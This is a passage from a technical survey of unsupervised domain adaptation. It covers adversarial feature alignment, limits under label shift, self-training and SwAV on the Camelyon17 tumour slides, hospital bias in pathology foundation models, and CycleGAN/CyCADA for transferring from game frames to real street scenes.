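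Gains also depend heavily on the source-only model. For adaptation from SVHN to MNIST, Ganin and Lempitsky reported that accuracy rose from 59.2% to 71.1%, Ganin and colleagues reported a rise from 54.9% to 73.9%, and Siry and colleagues, using a larger network, reported a rise from 65% to 71%. The adapted scores are within three points of each other, but the gains range from 6 to 19 points.

On Office-31, Ganin and colleagues started from a network pretrained on ImageNet. They compared DANN with two methods based on MMD: DDC, which matches average features, and DAN, which expands the features with kernels before matching their averages.

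| Method | Amazon → webcam | SLR → webcam | Webcam → SLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 64.2% | 96.1% | 97.8% |
| DDC | 61.8% | 95.0% | 98.5% |
| DAN | 68.5% | 96.0% | 99.0% |
| DANN | 73.0% | 96.4% | 99.2% |

Only the transfer from Amazon leaves much room for improvement, since a source-only model already handles a change of camera almost perfectly. DDC and DANN used the same network, so comparing them is the fairest test of the domain head. DANN led by 11 points on the Amazon transfer. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on the target domain, so we can't tell what share of the gap DANN closed.

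DANN's advantage disappeared when Siry and colleagues repeated the Office-31 tests with ResNet-18, a later network also pretrained on ImageNet. DANN lowered accuracy on average, and by 8 points when adapting from SLR to webcam photos. Better features had also erased the advantage of Khosla's method on the older photo collections.

The pretrained features already placed most target images near source images of the same class. Siry and colleagues gave each target image the most common label among its 50 nearest source images. With features trained only on ImageNet, this rule was right for between 71% and 100% of images on the four Office-31 transfers they tried. An alignment method can improve such features only a little and can disturb them.

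DANN helped even less with text. Ganin and colleagues trained on the Amazon reviews, whose four product types allow twelve transfers from one type to another. Average accuracy across the twelve rose from 76.1% for an ordinary network to 76.3% for DANN. They reported an 87% probability that DANN was better, but a gain of 0.2 points is too small to matter much in practice.

Using the unlabelled reviews in a different way helped more. A method called mSDA learns features by reconstructing reviews from damaged copies, using text from both domains. With these features, the ordinary network averaged 80.3% and DANN 81.3%. Ganin and colleagues noted that mSDA made the domains easier to tell apart, which seems to contradict the theory behind DANN. But the theory only gives an upper limit on the error, and the actual error can be much lower.

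Alignment doesn't need an adversary either. Sun and colleagues point out that training with two opposed goals often fluctuates or fails to converge. They instead trained one feature extractor to classify source images and to solve simple puzzles on images from both domains, such as predicting a picture's rotation. The distance between the two domains' average features fell, although the loss didn't include it, and the method achieved the best published results at the time on four of seven benchmarks. Another puzzle, predicting the colours of a grey image, hardly helped. Colour and brightness often differ between domains for reasons unrelated to the objects, so a network that learns to predict them keeps the domains' features apart.

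### Adding the predicted class

DANN matches the domains as a whole and ignores which class an image belongs to. *Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (Long, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced the conditional domain-adversarial network (CDAN), which multiplies every feature by every predicted class probability and passes all the products to the domain head in place of the original features.

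Suppose half the images in each domain show mugs and half show keyboards. One feature averages 2 for mugs and 4 for keyboards in the source, but 4 for mugs and 2 for keyboards in the target, so its overall average is 3 in both domains. If the classifier recognises the objects correctly from other features, the products of this feature and the class probabilities average 1 (mug) and 2 (keyboard) in the source, and 2 and 1 in the target. The domain head can detect this mismatch. If it received the feature and the class probabilities side by side, without multiplying them, the average of each input would be the same in both domains.

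With 256 features and 31 classes, there are already 7,936 products. When there are more than 4,096, Long and colleagues compress them with a fixed random projection.

Wrong predictions would mislead the domain head, so one version of CDAN gives confident predictions more weight. *Learning from imperfect quantum data via unsupervised domain adaptation with classical shadows* (2026) gives the weight as 1 + e^(−H), where H is the entropy of the class probabilities, a measure of their uncertainty. A certain prediction has H = 0 and a weight of 2. An even guess among 31 classes still has a weight of 1.03, about half as much. The formula doesn't protect against confident mistakes, because CDAN has access only to the predicted classes, not the true ones.

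Long and colleagues reported that CDAN outperformed earlier methods on five benchmarks. Researchers still use it for new kinds of domain shift. For example, *Device Invariance using Domain Adaptation on Acoustic Scene Classification* (2026) applies it to sound recordings from different devices.

### When the proportions of the classes differ

Besides their example of a perfect alignment that leads to a target error of 100%, Zhao and colleagues proved a limit for two-class problems that applies whenever the proportions of the labels differ:

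source error + target error ≥ ½ (D_labels − D_features)².

D_labels is the distance between the two domains' label proportions, and D_features is the distance between their features. Both are Jensen–Shannon distances, which run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The limit holds when D_labels is at least as large as D_features. Better alignment makes D_features smaller, so the guaranteed error grows. Using a separate feature extractor for each domain does not remove this limit.

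Suppose, for example, that half the patients in the source domain are ill but only a tenth of those in the target domain are. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, any classifier that uses them must flag the same share q of patients as ill in both.

The error rate in a domain is at least the difference between the share flagged and the share ill, because each wrong prediction can account for only one patient's worth of that difference. The two error rates therefore sum to at least

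|0.5 − q| + |0.1 − q|,

which is never below 0.4. With 1,000 patients in each domain, a classifier that is perfect on the source flags 500 target patients. Only 100 of them can be ill, so at least 400 healthy patients receive a false alarm. A classifier that flags 300 in each domain misses at least 200 ill source patients and raises at least 200 false alarms in the target. Without alignment, a perfect classifier could flag 500 patients in one domain and 100 in the other.

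For these proportions, Zhao's formula guarantees only that the combined error is at least 0.07. This bound is weaker than the one from the direct argument because the formula has to cover every case. The direct argument also extends to imperfect alignment. If the flagged shares can differ by up to 0.1, the combined error is still at least 0.3.

CDAN has the same problem. If its products have the same distribution in both domains, the predictions do too, so the flagged shares are again equal.

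Zhao and colleagues then trained DANN on pairs of digit collections whose label proportions differ. Accuracy on the target rose within ten iterations, then slowly declined while accuracy on the source kept improving. They take this as support for the theorem, but the decline may have another cause. Ganin and colleagues saw a similar slight decline on Office-31, and it became much worse when they switched the domain head off, so alignment was limiting the decline in their case.

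Siry and colleagues provide better evidence with a controlled test, in which changing only the digit proportions reduced DANN's accuracy to 67%. On the same data, a looser alignment method reached 97%, two points below the source-only model. This method draws target images towards clusters of source images without making the overall distributions equal. The result suggests that much of DANN's loss in accuracy comes from forcing the distributions to match exactly.

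### When classes match the wrong classes

Alignment can match the wrong classes even when class proportions are the same in both domains. Suppose each of the ten digits makes up a tenth of both domains and forms its own cluster of features, and the clusters all have the same shape. The domain head cannot distinguish the domains when every digit is matched correctly, or when the target's 3s land on the source's 8s and its 8s on the source's 3s. There are 3,628,800 ways to pair the classes, all with the same domain loss, and only one is correct. The label loss does not rule out the wrong pairings because it uses only source images.

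The outcome depends mostly on where the features start. If most target 3s are already closer to the source's 3s than to any other digit, small adjustments will probably match the rest correctly. Siry and colleagues measured these starting points with their nearest-image rule, after training on source labels but before any alignment. From SVHN to MNIST, the rule was right for 56% of digits with a network trained from scratch and 84% with one pretrained on ImageNet. From MNIST to SVHN, the figures were 6% and 23%, compared with about 10% for guessing.

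This fits the results in both directions between SVHN and MNIST. SVHN's digits vary in font, size and colour, so a network trained on them learns features that also work for plain handwriting. MNIST's digits are all white strokes on black. In a plot of the features after DANN, the two datasets matched cleanly when adapting from SVHN to MNIST, but the classes were jumbled when adapting from MNIST to SVHN, where the pretrained network reached only 15% accuracy.

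Giving MNIST's digits and backgrounds random colours raised that to 60%. The comparison didn't include a source-only model trained on the recoloured digits, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from alignment rather than from more varied training images.

### RLSbench: changing the proportions on purpose

Most adaptation benchmarks have similar label proportions in source and target, so they don't reveal the problem in the medical example. *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) tests adaptation when both the proportions and the appearance of the classes change. It uses 14 datasets of images, text and tables, including tumour slides from different hospitals, which give 56 pairs of source and target. It resamples each target to randomly drawn class proportions at four levels of severity. With the original proportions as a fifth setting and two random draws per setting, this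 makes 560 pairs.

They compared 13 adaptation methods on these, training more than 30,000 models. They used only source labels to tune the training and decide when to stop it.

Adaptation often improved on the source-only model when the source and target data had similar class proportions. Under the most severe changes in proportions, nearly every popular method did worse than that model; the exception was Noisy Student, a form of self-training. Other self-training methods did worse, as did methods that only adjust an already trained model on target data, so the weakness extends well beyond adversarial alignment. Versions of DANN and CDAN that reweight the source classes to cope with changed proportions also often did worse than the source-only model.

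Garg and colleagues combined two known corrections that work with almost any method. The first balances the classes during training. Before each pass through the data, the model predicts labels for the target images, and training then draws equal numbers from each predicted class. It also draws equal numbers from each source class, using the true labels. In the medical example, about half the patients in each domain would then be ill, and the lower limit of 0.4 would disappear. If the model mislabels many target patients, however, it will also balance them badly.

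The second correction adjusts the finished classifier to the target's real proportions. It multiplies each predicted probability by the estimated share of that class in the target and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a classifier trained on balanced data gives a patient a 60% chance of being ill, and 10% of target patients are ill. The corrected probability is

0.1 × 0.6 / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 14%,

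so the classifier no longer flags this patient.

The share of ill patients in the target has to be estimated from unlabelled data. One method uses the classifier's error rates on the source. If the classifier flags 90% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones in the source, and 27% of all patients in the target, then the share p of ill patients in the target satisfies 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.27, which gives p = 10%.

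This assumes that the error rates stay the same, as they do under pure label shift. Suppose the classifier flags only 10% of healthy patients at the target hospital. It would then flag 18% of all patients, and the same calculation would give an impossible share of −3%. Real changes in proportions often come with other changes. Garg and colleagues mention the COVID-19 epidemic, when the share of positive cases changed along with treatments, patients' ages and the virus itself.

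Even so, the corrections usually helped. When class proportions changed a lot, they often added 2 to 10 percentage points to a method's accuracy, and without such changes they changed it by less than half a point. With both corrections, FixMatch, a self-training method, had the best average on images, and CDAN had the best average on tables. On text, the best choice was a source-only model with adjusted probabilities, which uses the unlabelled target data only to estimate the class proportions.

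Two details of the experiment affect how to read older results. The source-only models in RLSbench scored higher than earlier papers had reported, partly because they were trained with the same image alterations and tuned as carefully as the adaptation methods. When Garg and colleagues used target labels to decide when to stop training, accuracy changed by about 2 points on image data and 8 on tabular data, which is as large as many of the gains that adaptation papers report.

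## Tumour slides from five hospitals: learning from unlabelled images

Hospitals scan far more tissue slides than pathologists have time to label, so pathology is a natural place to try methods that learn from unlabelled images. A standard test is Camelyon17-WILDS, which is part of WILDS, a benchmark of domain changes that occur in practice. Its slides come from five Dutch hospitals and show lymph nodes of breast cancer patients, and the task is to detect tissue to which the cancer has spread.

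A whole slide is too large for an ordinary network, so the dataset consists of 96-by-96-pixel patches. A patch counts as tumour if experts marked any pixel in its central 32-by-32 square as tumour. The first version of WILDS had only labelled patches. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) introduced WILDS 2.0, which added about three million unlabelled patches.

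| Hospital | Role | Labelled patches | Unlabelled patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | Source | 302,436 for training, 33,560 for testing | 1,799,247 |
| 4 | Choosing settings | 34,904 | 600,030 |
| 5 | Target | 85,054, for testing only | 600,030 |

For each hospital, the labelled patches come from ten slides and the unlabelled ones from 90 others. Half of the labelled patches contain tumour. The unlabelled patches are a random sample, and only about 5% of patches on a typical slide contain tumour.

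Slides from different hospitals look different even when the tissue is the same. Laboratories dye tissue with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. The dyes, procedures and scanners vary between laboratories. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the five hospitals used the same 3DHistech scanner, while the other two used a Hamamatsu and a Philips.

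### Four ways to use unlabelled patches

Pseudo-Label is the simplest of the self-training methods in WILDS 2.0. It minimises

source loss + μ × target loss,

where the source loss uses true labels and the target loss uses the model's own predictions as labels. Only patches with a predicted probability above a threshold τ count towards the target loss. Sagawa and colleagues tried thresholds between 0.7 and 0.95. Because early predictions are mostly wrong, they started μ at zero and raised it steadily over the first 40% of training.

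FixMatch predicts each pseudo-label from a lightly altered copy of the patch, such as one flipped left to right. It then trains the model to give the same answer for a heavily altered copy, such as one with changed colours and a blanked-out square. Suppose the model gives the flipped copy a 96% chance of being tumour and the recoloured copy 60%. If the threshold is 95%, FixMatch labels the patch "tumour" and training pushes the 60% upwards, which teaches the model to ignore the change of colour.

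Both methods recompute the pseudo-labels in every training batch. Noisy Student changes them much less often:

1. Train a teacher on the labelled source patches until it stops improving.
2. Let the teacher label all the unlabelled patches, and keep those labels fixed.
3. Train a student on the source labels and the pseudo-labels together, with heavily altered images and with half of its final features randomly switched off at each step.
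4. Make the student the new teacher and repeat.

In WILDS 2.0 there were two such rounds. Noisy Student has no confidence threshold, so every unlabelled patch counts.

SwAV learns from the patches without pseudo-labels for the task. It makes several views of each patch using random crops, colour changes, blurring and sometimes conversion to grey. The network assigns each view to one of a set of learned clusters and is trained to predict one view's cluster from another view of the same patch. Since a patch and its grey copy should end up in the same cluster, the network has to rely on the structure of the tissue more than its colour. A rule that spreads the patches across the clusters stops the network from putting them all in one. Researchers then add a classifier and train the whole network on source labels.

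### How wrong pseudo-labels reinforce themselves

Suppose that 80% of dark patches at the source hospitals contain tumour, because crowded nuclei absorb more dye. Hospital 5 stains everything more heavily, and only 20% of its dark patches contain tumour. A model trained on the source patches that judges only by darkness gives every dark patch an 80% chance of being tumour, including those from Hospital 5.

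| | Dark patches in training | Labelled tumour | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source patches only | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| After 200 patches from hospital 5 | 300 | 280 | 93% |
| After 200 more | 500 | 480 | 96% |

With a threshold of 0.7, the model labels all 400 new patches "tumour", although 320 of them are normal. It becomes more confident with each round. A threshold of 0.9 would have excluded the patches at the start. But if 95% of dark source patches had contained tumour, the model would have made the same mistakes even at 0.9.

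Noisy Student keeps the teacher's labels unchanged for a whole round, which limits how often a mistake can feed back into the labels but doesn't correct it. In this example, a fully trained teacher would mislabel the same dark patches.

### When unlabelled data can help

Most self-training relies on the cluster assumption, which is that examples close together in a dense group usually share a label. The boundary between classes should therefore run through a sparse region, which a model can locate using unlabelled data.

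In a simplified example, a classifier uses one measurement per patch and labels values above 4 as tumour. At the target hospital, normal patches are spread evenly between 2.5 and 4.5, and an equal number of tumour patches are spread evenly between 6.5 and 8.5. The source boundary of 4 mislabels a quarter of the normal patches. The patches it labels normal average 3.25, and those it labels tumour average 6.85. Moving the boundary halfway between these averages, to 5.05, places it in the gap between the two groups, so every patch is on the correct side.

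If heavier staining adds another 2 to every measurement, normal patches lie between 4.5 and 6.5 and tumour patches between 8.5 and 10.5. The gap is just as wide, but the source boundary at 4 now labels every target patch as tumour, so repeating the procedure on the target data can't find the gap. As with feature alignment, the result depends on whether most target examples start near the correct class.

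Schölkopf and colleagues gave a more general argument in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012), which *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) restates. They assume that the distribution of a cause carries no information about the mechanism that turns it into an effect. Suppose a model predicts crop yield from rainfall, so the input causes the label. Under this assumption, records of how often it rains don't show how rain affects crops unless they include yields. Unlabelled data should therefore be useless for tasks where the input causes the label.

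Unlabelled inputs can help when the label causes the input. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) reports that a meta-analysis of published benchmarks was consistent with this prediction. A tumour changes how tissue looks, so tumour and normal patches may form separate groups even without labels. Tumour slides therefore fit this case if the label means the disease itself. Camelyon17 is less clear, because its recorded label is a pathologist's judgement of the image, so the image also influences the label.

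The same argument makes covariate shift less likely in pathology. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* explains that the relation between input and label should stay fixed across domains when inputs cause labels, but not in general when labels cause inputs. For example, the dark patches have an 80% chance of being tumour at the source hospitals but a 20% chance at hospital 5. So in tasks where unlabelled data can help, the source's relation between image and label may not hold elsewhere.

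In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018), Oliver, Odena and colleagues tested methods on unlabelled images that did not match the labelled ones. Earlier benchmarks had usually hidden most of the labels in a single collection, so the two sets matched. Accuracy could fall substantially when the unlabelled set also contained images from outside the labelled distribution, such as images of other classes. A method that has to choose between "cat" and "dog" may confidently label a photograph of a lorry as one of them.

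They also found that papers often underreported how well models did without any unlabelled data. *RealMix* (2019), which summarises these tests, adds that fine-tuning a pretrained network on only the labelled images often beat semi-supervised learning. Its own method still improved on supervised training when the unlabelled images came from a very different distribution, so a mismatch does not always cause harm.

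### Results at the fifth hospital

Sagawa and colleagues tried ten random combinations of settings for each method, leaving SwAV's pretraining settings at their defaults, and chose among them using labels from hospital 4. They made this choice without labels from hospital 5, so it was not oracle selection. A team that copies the procedure still needs labels from a hospital outside its training set.

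The table gives accuracy on balanced test sets, with the standard deviation across training runs in brackets. Every method except the one in the first row used altered images in training.

| Method | Hospital 5 | Hospitals 1–3 |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only, unaltered images | 70.8% (7.2) | 85.8% (1.9) |
| Source-only | 82.0% (7.4) | 90.6% (1.2) |
| CORAL | 77.9% (6.6) | 90.4% (0.9) |
| DANN | 68.4% (9.2) | 86.9% (2.2) |
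| Pseudo-Label | 67.7% (8.2) | 91.3% (1.3) |
| FixMatch | 71.0% (4.9) | 91.3% (1.1) |
| Noisy Student | 86.7% (1.7) | 93.2% (0.5) |
| SwAV | 91.4% (2.0) | 92.3% (0.4) |

Randomly altering the source images raised accuracy at hospital 5 by 11.2 points without any data from that hospital. The alterations include colour changes, which imitate differences in staining. The gain was only between 1 and 2 points on other image datasets in the study, presumably because the alterations resemble the change between domains less closely.

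DANN, Pseudo-Label and FixMatch then lost most or all of that gain. Compared with the 70.8% model, FixMatch would have shown a small gain instead of a loss of 11 points. CORAL's deficit of 4.1 points is less certain, because its standard error would be about 3 points even with ten runs per method, the most that any dataset in the study had.

Accuracy at the source hospitals did not indicate how well a method would do on hospital 5. Pseudo-Label and FixMatch were both slightly more accurate than the source-only model on hospitals 1–3, but Pseudo-Label was 14 points less accurate than that model on hospital 5.

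SwAV's accuracy at hospital 5 was within one point of its accuracy at the source hospitals. The study included no model trained on hospital 5's labels, so we cannot calculate the share of the gap closed. SwAV and Noisy Student also made accuracy vary less between models trained in the same way. Source-only models had a standard deviation of 7.4 points at hospital 5, so two of them could easily differ by ten points.

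### Why similar methods gave opposite results

The difference in tumour proportions is one possible explanation for DANN's failure, because perfect alignment forces a classifier to flag the same share of patches as tumour in both sets. A classifier that was perfect on the source would flag half of the unlabelled target patches, though only about 5% contain tumour. It would wrongly flag at least 47% of the normal patches, so its accuracy on a balanced test set could not exceed about 76%.

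Self-training faces a similar difficulty. If the 82% source-only model made mistakes equally often on tumour and normal patches, then among 1,000 unlabelled patches it would correctly flag 41 of the 50 tumours and wrongly flag 171 normal patches. About four in five of its "tumour" labels would be false. Noisy Student started from such a teacher, used all of the teacher's labels, and still improved. It was also the exception among popular methods in RLSbench when class proportions changed severely.

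One possible reason is that many of the teacher's mistakes vary from patch to patch. A student that must predict from altered images and half of its features cannot easily memorise individual mistakes, so some of them average out. In the dark-patch example, every mistake had the same cause, so averaging would not help.

Sagawa and colleagues suggest that updating pseudo-labels in every batch hurt FixMatch. They point to Noisy Student, which also uses pseudo-labels and altered images but generates the labels only after its teacher has finished training. The comparison doesn't isolate that difference, because Noisy Student also lacked a confidence threshold, switched off some features and normalised its data differently. Batch normalisation rescales features by the average and spread of the current batch. These batches mixed source and target images for the four methods that fell below the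 baseline, while Noisy Student and SwAV kept them separate.

FixMatch may also have fallen below the source-only model on Camelyon17 because the networks started from random weights, so its earliest pseudo-labels came from an untrained network. But FixMatch also fell below the source-only model on satellite images in the same study, where the networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet.

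### Camera traps, satellites and sketches

The camera-trap task is to name the animal in a photograph from an automatic camera, choosing from 182 classes. The source images come from 243 cameras and the target images from 48 others. The 819,120 unlabelled images come from 3,215 further cameras, none in the target. The satellite task is to identify which of 62 kinds of building or land use an image shows. Its source images date from before 2013 and its target images from 2016 to 2018. The score is the model's accuracy in the world region where it does worst.

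As a control, Sagawa and colleagues also ran the methods on DomainNet, a popular adaptation benchmark of objects in different visual styles, with photographs as the source and sketches as the target. Camera-trap scores are macro F1, the average over classes of a score that reflects both missed animals and false identifications.

| Method | Camera traps (F1) | Satellite images | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
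| Source-only | 32.2 | 34.8% | 35.9% |
| CORAL | 27.9 | 34.1% | 33.6% |
| DANN | 31.9 | 34.6% | 39.4% |
| Pseudo-Label | 30.3 | 33.7% | 36.1% |
| FixMatch | 31.0 | 32.1% | 50.2% |
| Noisy Student | 32.1 | 37.8% | 39.7% |
| SwAV | 29.0 | 36.3% | 38.2% |
| Trained with the hidden labels | 44.0 | 58.7% | – |

The last row shows the score an ordinary model reached when the researchers gave it the true labels of the "unlabelled" images. On satellite images, Noisy Student closed 13% of the gap to that score and SwAV closed 6%. No method closed any of the gap on camera traps, and the lack of target images may have contributed. The images from the extra cameras did contain useful information, since adding their true labels raised the score by almost 12 points.

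On sketches, every method except CORAL scored above the source-only model, although Pseudo-Label's lead of 0.2 points is too small to count as an improvement. FixMatch gained more than 14 points, so a faulty implementation is unlikely to explain its failure on tumour slides. For DomainNet, however, the researchers followed common practice and used target labels to choose settings. This oracle selection could explain some of the smaller gains, but probably not all of FixMatch's.

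Unlabelled data helped little on the remaining WILDS 2.0 datasets. Noisy Student and SwAV both did worse than the source-only model at estimating the wealth of African villages from satellite images, a task where the model predicts a number rather than a class. No method improved on the source-only model at finding wheat heads in photographs or predicting the activity of molecules. For online comments and product reviews, the differences were small. Random recolouring has no obvious equivalent for molecules or text, and cropping or shifting a wheat photograph also changes the correct answer.

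### Foundation models that encode the hospital

SwAV learned from 600,030 patches from one target hospital. Pathology foundation models apply self-supervised learning on a much larger scale. The largest have a billion or more parameters and learned from millions of slides. Users typically leave the network unchanged and train a small classifier on its features. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) compared twelve such models with older convolutional networks. The foundation models were more robust to altered images and to test data chosen to differ from the training data. Medium-sized models did at least as well as larger ones.

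Features from these models still reveal where a slide came from. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) trained simple classifiers on the features that ten foundation models extracted from 2,000 patches in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection. The patches covered five cancer types and five medical centres. The classifiers identified the centre correctly for 93% to 99% of patches and the cancer type for at most 83%. Some of the accuracy on centres may come from recognising individual slides, because each slide supplied ten patches and de Jong et al. do not say that training and test patches came from different slides.

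To compare the two kinds of information, de Jong and colleagues looked at the 50 patches with the most similar features to each patch and defined a robustness index:

neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre,

with both counts summed over all patches. If 30 of 50 neighbours share the cancer type and 40 share the centre, the index is 0.75. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. Only Virchow2, at 1.2, scored above 1, which means that cancer type influenced similarity more than the centre did.

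A model can recognise a hospital without making more mistakes on the task, as the photo collections showed. De Jong and colleagues therefore traced the mistakes of a classifier that gives each patch the most common cancer type among its nearest neighbours. For breast and colon cancer, which each had data from all five hospitals, they examined the neighbours responsible for each mistake. If the hospital had no influence, about a fifth of these neighbours would come from the same hospital as the misclassified patch. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did.

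This is good evidence of harm for classifiers based on neighbours. A logistic regression can in principle ignore features that encode the centre, but De Jong and colleagues found that it made more mistakes on the patches that nearest neighbours misclassified because of their centre. This overlap is weaker evidence of harm, because a patch with little visible tissue might be hard for any classifier, and its neighbours might share its centre because there is little else to compare.

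Kömen and colleagues later built PathoROB, a larger benchmark with 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. They changed the index so that 1 means full robustness, and its scores cannot be compared with the earlier ratios. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for prostate cancer, reports that the 20 models tested on PathoROB scored between 0.463 and 0.877. Models with more training data tended to score higher (correlation 0.692).

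*A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) proposes another measure and finds that 20 models rank in a similar order on three benchmarks, with a rank correlation of about 0.90. So a model's score on existing slides is probably some guide to its robustness on new ones.

Camelyon is the hardest of PathoROB's three datasets. In tests by Filiot and colleagues, ten foundation models averaged 0.52 on it, compared with 0.77 and 0.89 on the other two. Phikon-v2 scored only 0.019 on Camelyon. When an algorithm sorted its features into groups, the groups matched the hospitals fairly well but had no relation to whether a patch contained tumour.

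In a plot of Phikon-v2's features, images from the three hospitals with the 3DHistech scanner formed a single cluster, while images from each of the other two hospitals formed their own. This suggests that the scanner affects these features more than the hospital does, although the three hospitals may also have similar staining.

### Recolouring slides and correcting features

Stain normalisation tries to remove colour differences before a model sees the slide. A common version measures how much light each pixel absorbs and treats this as a mixture of the two dyes:

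absorbed light ≈ h × haematoxylin colour + e × eosin colour.

Software estimates the two dye colours on each slide, calculates the amounts h and e for every pixel, and redraws the slide with the dye colours of a reference slide. Many versions also rescale the amounts, so that a heavily stained slide becomes as light as the reference. This rescaling can remove biological differences as well as staining differences. A slide full of tumour has more nuclei and therefore more haematoxylin, so matching its total to a healthy slide's makes the tumour look paler. Normalisation also doesn't remove other traces of the scanner, such as sharpness.

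Batch correction works on the features instead. The simplest form subtracts each hospital's average from its feature values. Suppose a feature equals 1 for tumour and 0 for normal tissue, and that half of one hospital's patches and 5% of another's contain tumour. After subtraction, tumour patches have the value 0.5 at the first hospital and 0.95 at the second, and normal patches have −0.5 and −0.05, so the same kind of tissue no longer has the same value at both hospitals. De Jong and colleagues expected this kind of problem, because hospitals treat different patients and information about the centre overlaps with information about disease.

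Kömen and colleagues combined stain normalisation with batch correction, and as *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports, accuracy still dropped between medical centres.

Changing the foundation model itself has raised the robustness scores more clearly. Filiot and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Waiv, fine-tuned ten models and raised their average PathoROB index from 0.72 to 0.87. None of the five Camelyon hospitals supplied data for the fine-tuning. Phikon-v2's score on the Camelyon slides rose from 0.019 to 0.702, and its features now grouped largely by tumour versus normal tissue and no longer by hospital. The older Phikon improved much less, from 0.011 to 0.244.

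The effect on practical tasks was smaller. The 43% increase in performance that Filiot and colleagues report is in a score based on the models' ranks. The average score on 63 slide-level tasks, such as grading tumours and predicting survival, rose from 54.9 to 56.6. The average correlation between predicted and measured gene activity rose from 0.398 to 0.411. The researchers observed no trade-off in the overall results, though a few individual scores fell, such as the accuracy of a simple classifier on UNI2-h's features, which went from 86.3% to 85.5%.

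*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that fine-tuning also raised the index for every model tested, by 0.048 to 0.366. The scores levelled off near 0.9, and models that started high gained little. For every model, patches from The Cancer Genome Atlas had slightly fewer neighbours of their own biological class after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may therefore have removed some useful information along with the traces of stain and scanner.

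## From video-game streets to real ones: image translation and self-training

Unlabelled target images have helped most with street scenes. In the standard test, researchers train a network on labelled frames from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, then have it label every pixel of real photographs. Adapted networks scored about 40 out of 100 on this test in 2017 and 76 in 2022. Networks trained on labelled real photographs reach about 85.

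The GTA5 dataset contains 24,966 game frames. The target is Cityscapes, a set of photographs from 50 cities, mostly in Germany. Both use the same 19 classes, such as road, pavement, rider and bus. A person takes about an hour and a half to label one Cityscapes photograph (Hoyer, Dai and Van Gool, *DAFormer*, 2021), while software can label game frames automatically. Researchers adapt their models on the 2,975 training photographs without using the labels. They report scores on the 500 validation photographs because the labels of the official test set are not available (*Category-Adaptive Domain Adaptation for Semantic Segmentation*, 2021).

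The usual score is mean intersection-over-union (mIoU). The score for each class is the number of its pixels the model labelled correctly, divided by the number that either belong to the class or received its label. The mIoU is the average over the classes. If a photograph has 900 pixels of road and 100 of bicycle, and a model labels all the road correctly but mistakes half the bicycle for road, it scores 50/100 = 50% for bicycle and 900/950 = 95% for road, so its mIoU is 72%. A model that labels everything as road gets 90% of the pixels right, but its mIoU is 45%.

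### CycleGAN: translating there and back

One way to use the unlabelled photographs is image translation, which here means redrawing the labelled game frames in their style. No real photograph shows the same scene as a game frame, so the translator has to learn from two unrelated piles of images. Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, introduced the standard method, CycleGAN. It trains four networks together: a generator G that turns game frames into photographs, a generator F that turns photographs into game frames, and one discriminator for each style. A training step works like this:

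1. Take a game frame x and an unrelated photograph y.
2. Use G to redraw x as a photograph and F to redraw y as a game frame.
3. Train one discriminator to tell real photographs from G's output, and the other to tell real game frames from F's output.
4. Translate both images back, which gives F(G(x)) and G(F(y)), and measure how far they differ from the originals, pixel by pixel.
5. Change the generators to fool the discriminators and to make the differences from step 4 smaller.

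The generators minimise

adversarial loss of G + adversarial loss of F + 10 × cycle loss,

where the cycle loss is the average of |F(G(x)) − x| plus the average of |G(F(y)) − y|.

With the adversarial losses alone, G could turn a game frame into any realistic street image, even one that no longer matched the frame's labels. The cycle loss rules out many such translations by requiring F to recover the original frame from G's output.

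A reversible translation can still change what the image shows. If G turns every tree into a building and F turns those buildings back into the original trees, the cycle loss is zero but the labels no longer match the translated image. In a brain scan, a similar change could add or remove a tumour.

### What CyCADA adds

In *CyCADA*, Hoffman, Tzeng and colleagues (2017) used CycleGAN to turn house numbers from SVHN into MNIST-style handwriting. Some digits became convincing examples of a different digit, then returned to the correct house number when translated back.

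Their method adds two losses. The first is a semantic-consistency loss. They train a classifier f on the source labels, freeze it, and penalise the generators whenever its prediction changes during translation:

loss(f(G(x)), f(x)) + loss(f(F(y)), f(y)).

The second addition is adversarial feature alignment, as in DANN, between translated source images and real target images.

The semantic loss depends on a classifier that is unreliable on the target domain. Trained on SVHN alone, it correctly classified 67.1% of MNIST digits. When Hoffman and colleagues kept the semantic loss but removed the cycle loss, some digits still changed class. With both losses, a classifier trained on the translated digits reached 70.3% accuracy. Adding feature alignment raised this to 90.4%, compared with 99.2% for a model trained on MNIST.

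CyCADA left the semantic loss out of its street-scene experiments because it needed too much memory. It translated the game frames, trained a segmentation network on the results with the original labels, and then aligned the network's features with those of real photographs. The street results therefore test only the cycle loss and feature alignment.

| First network in CyCADA | Source-only | Adapted | Target-trained | Share of gap closed |
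|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels labelled correctly | 54.0% | 83.6% | 93.1% | 76% |
| mIoU | 17.9 | 35.4 | 60.3 | 41% |

The two measures differ because most of the improvement was in common classes. The score for road rose from 26.0 to 85.2, while the score for bicycles stayed at zero. Hoffman and colleagues noted that bicycles and trains are poorly represented in GTA5.

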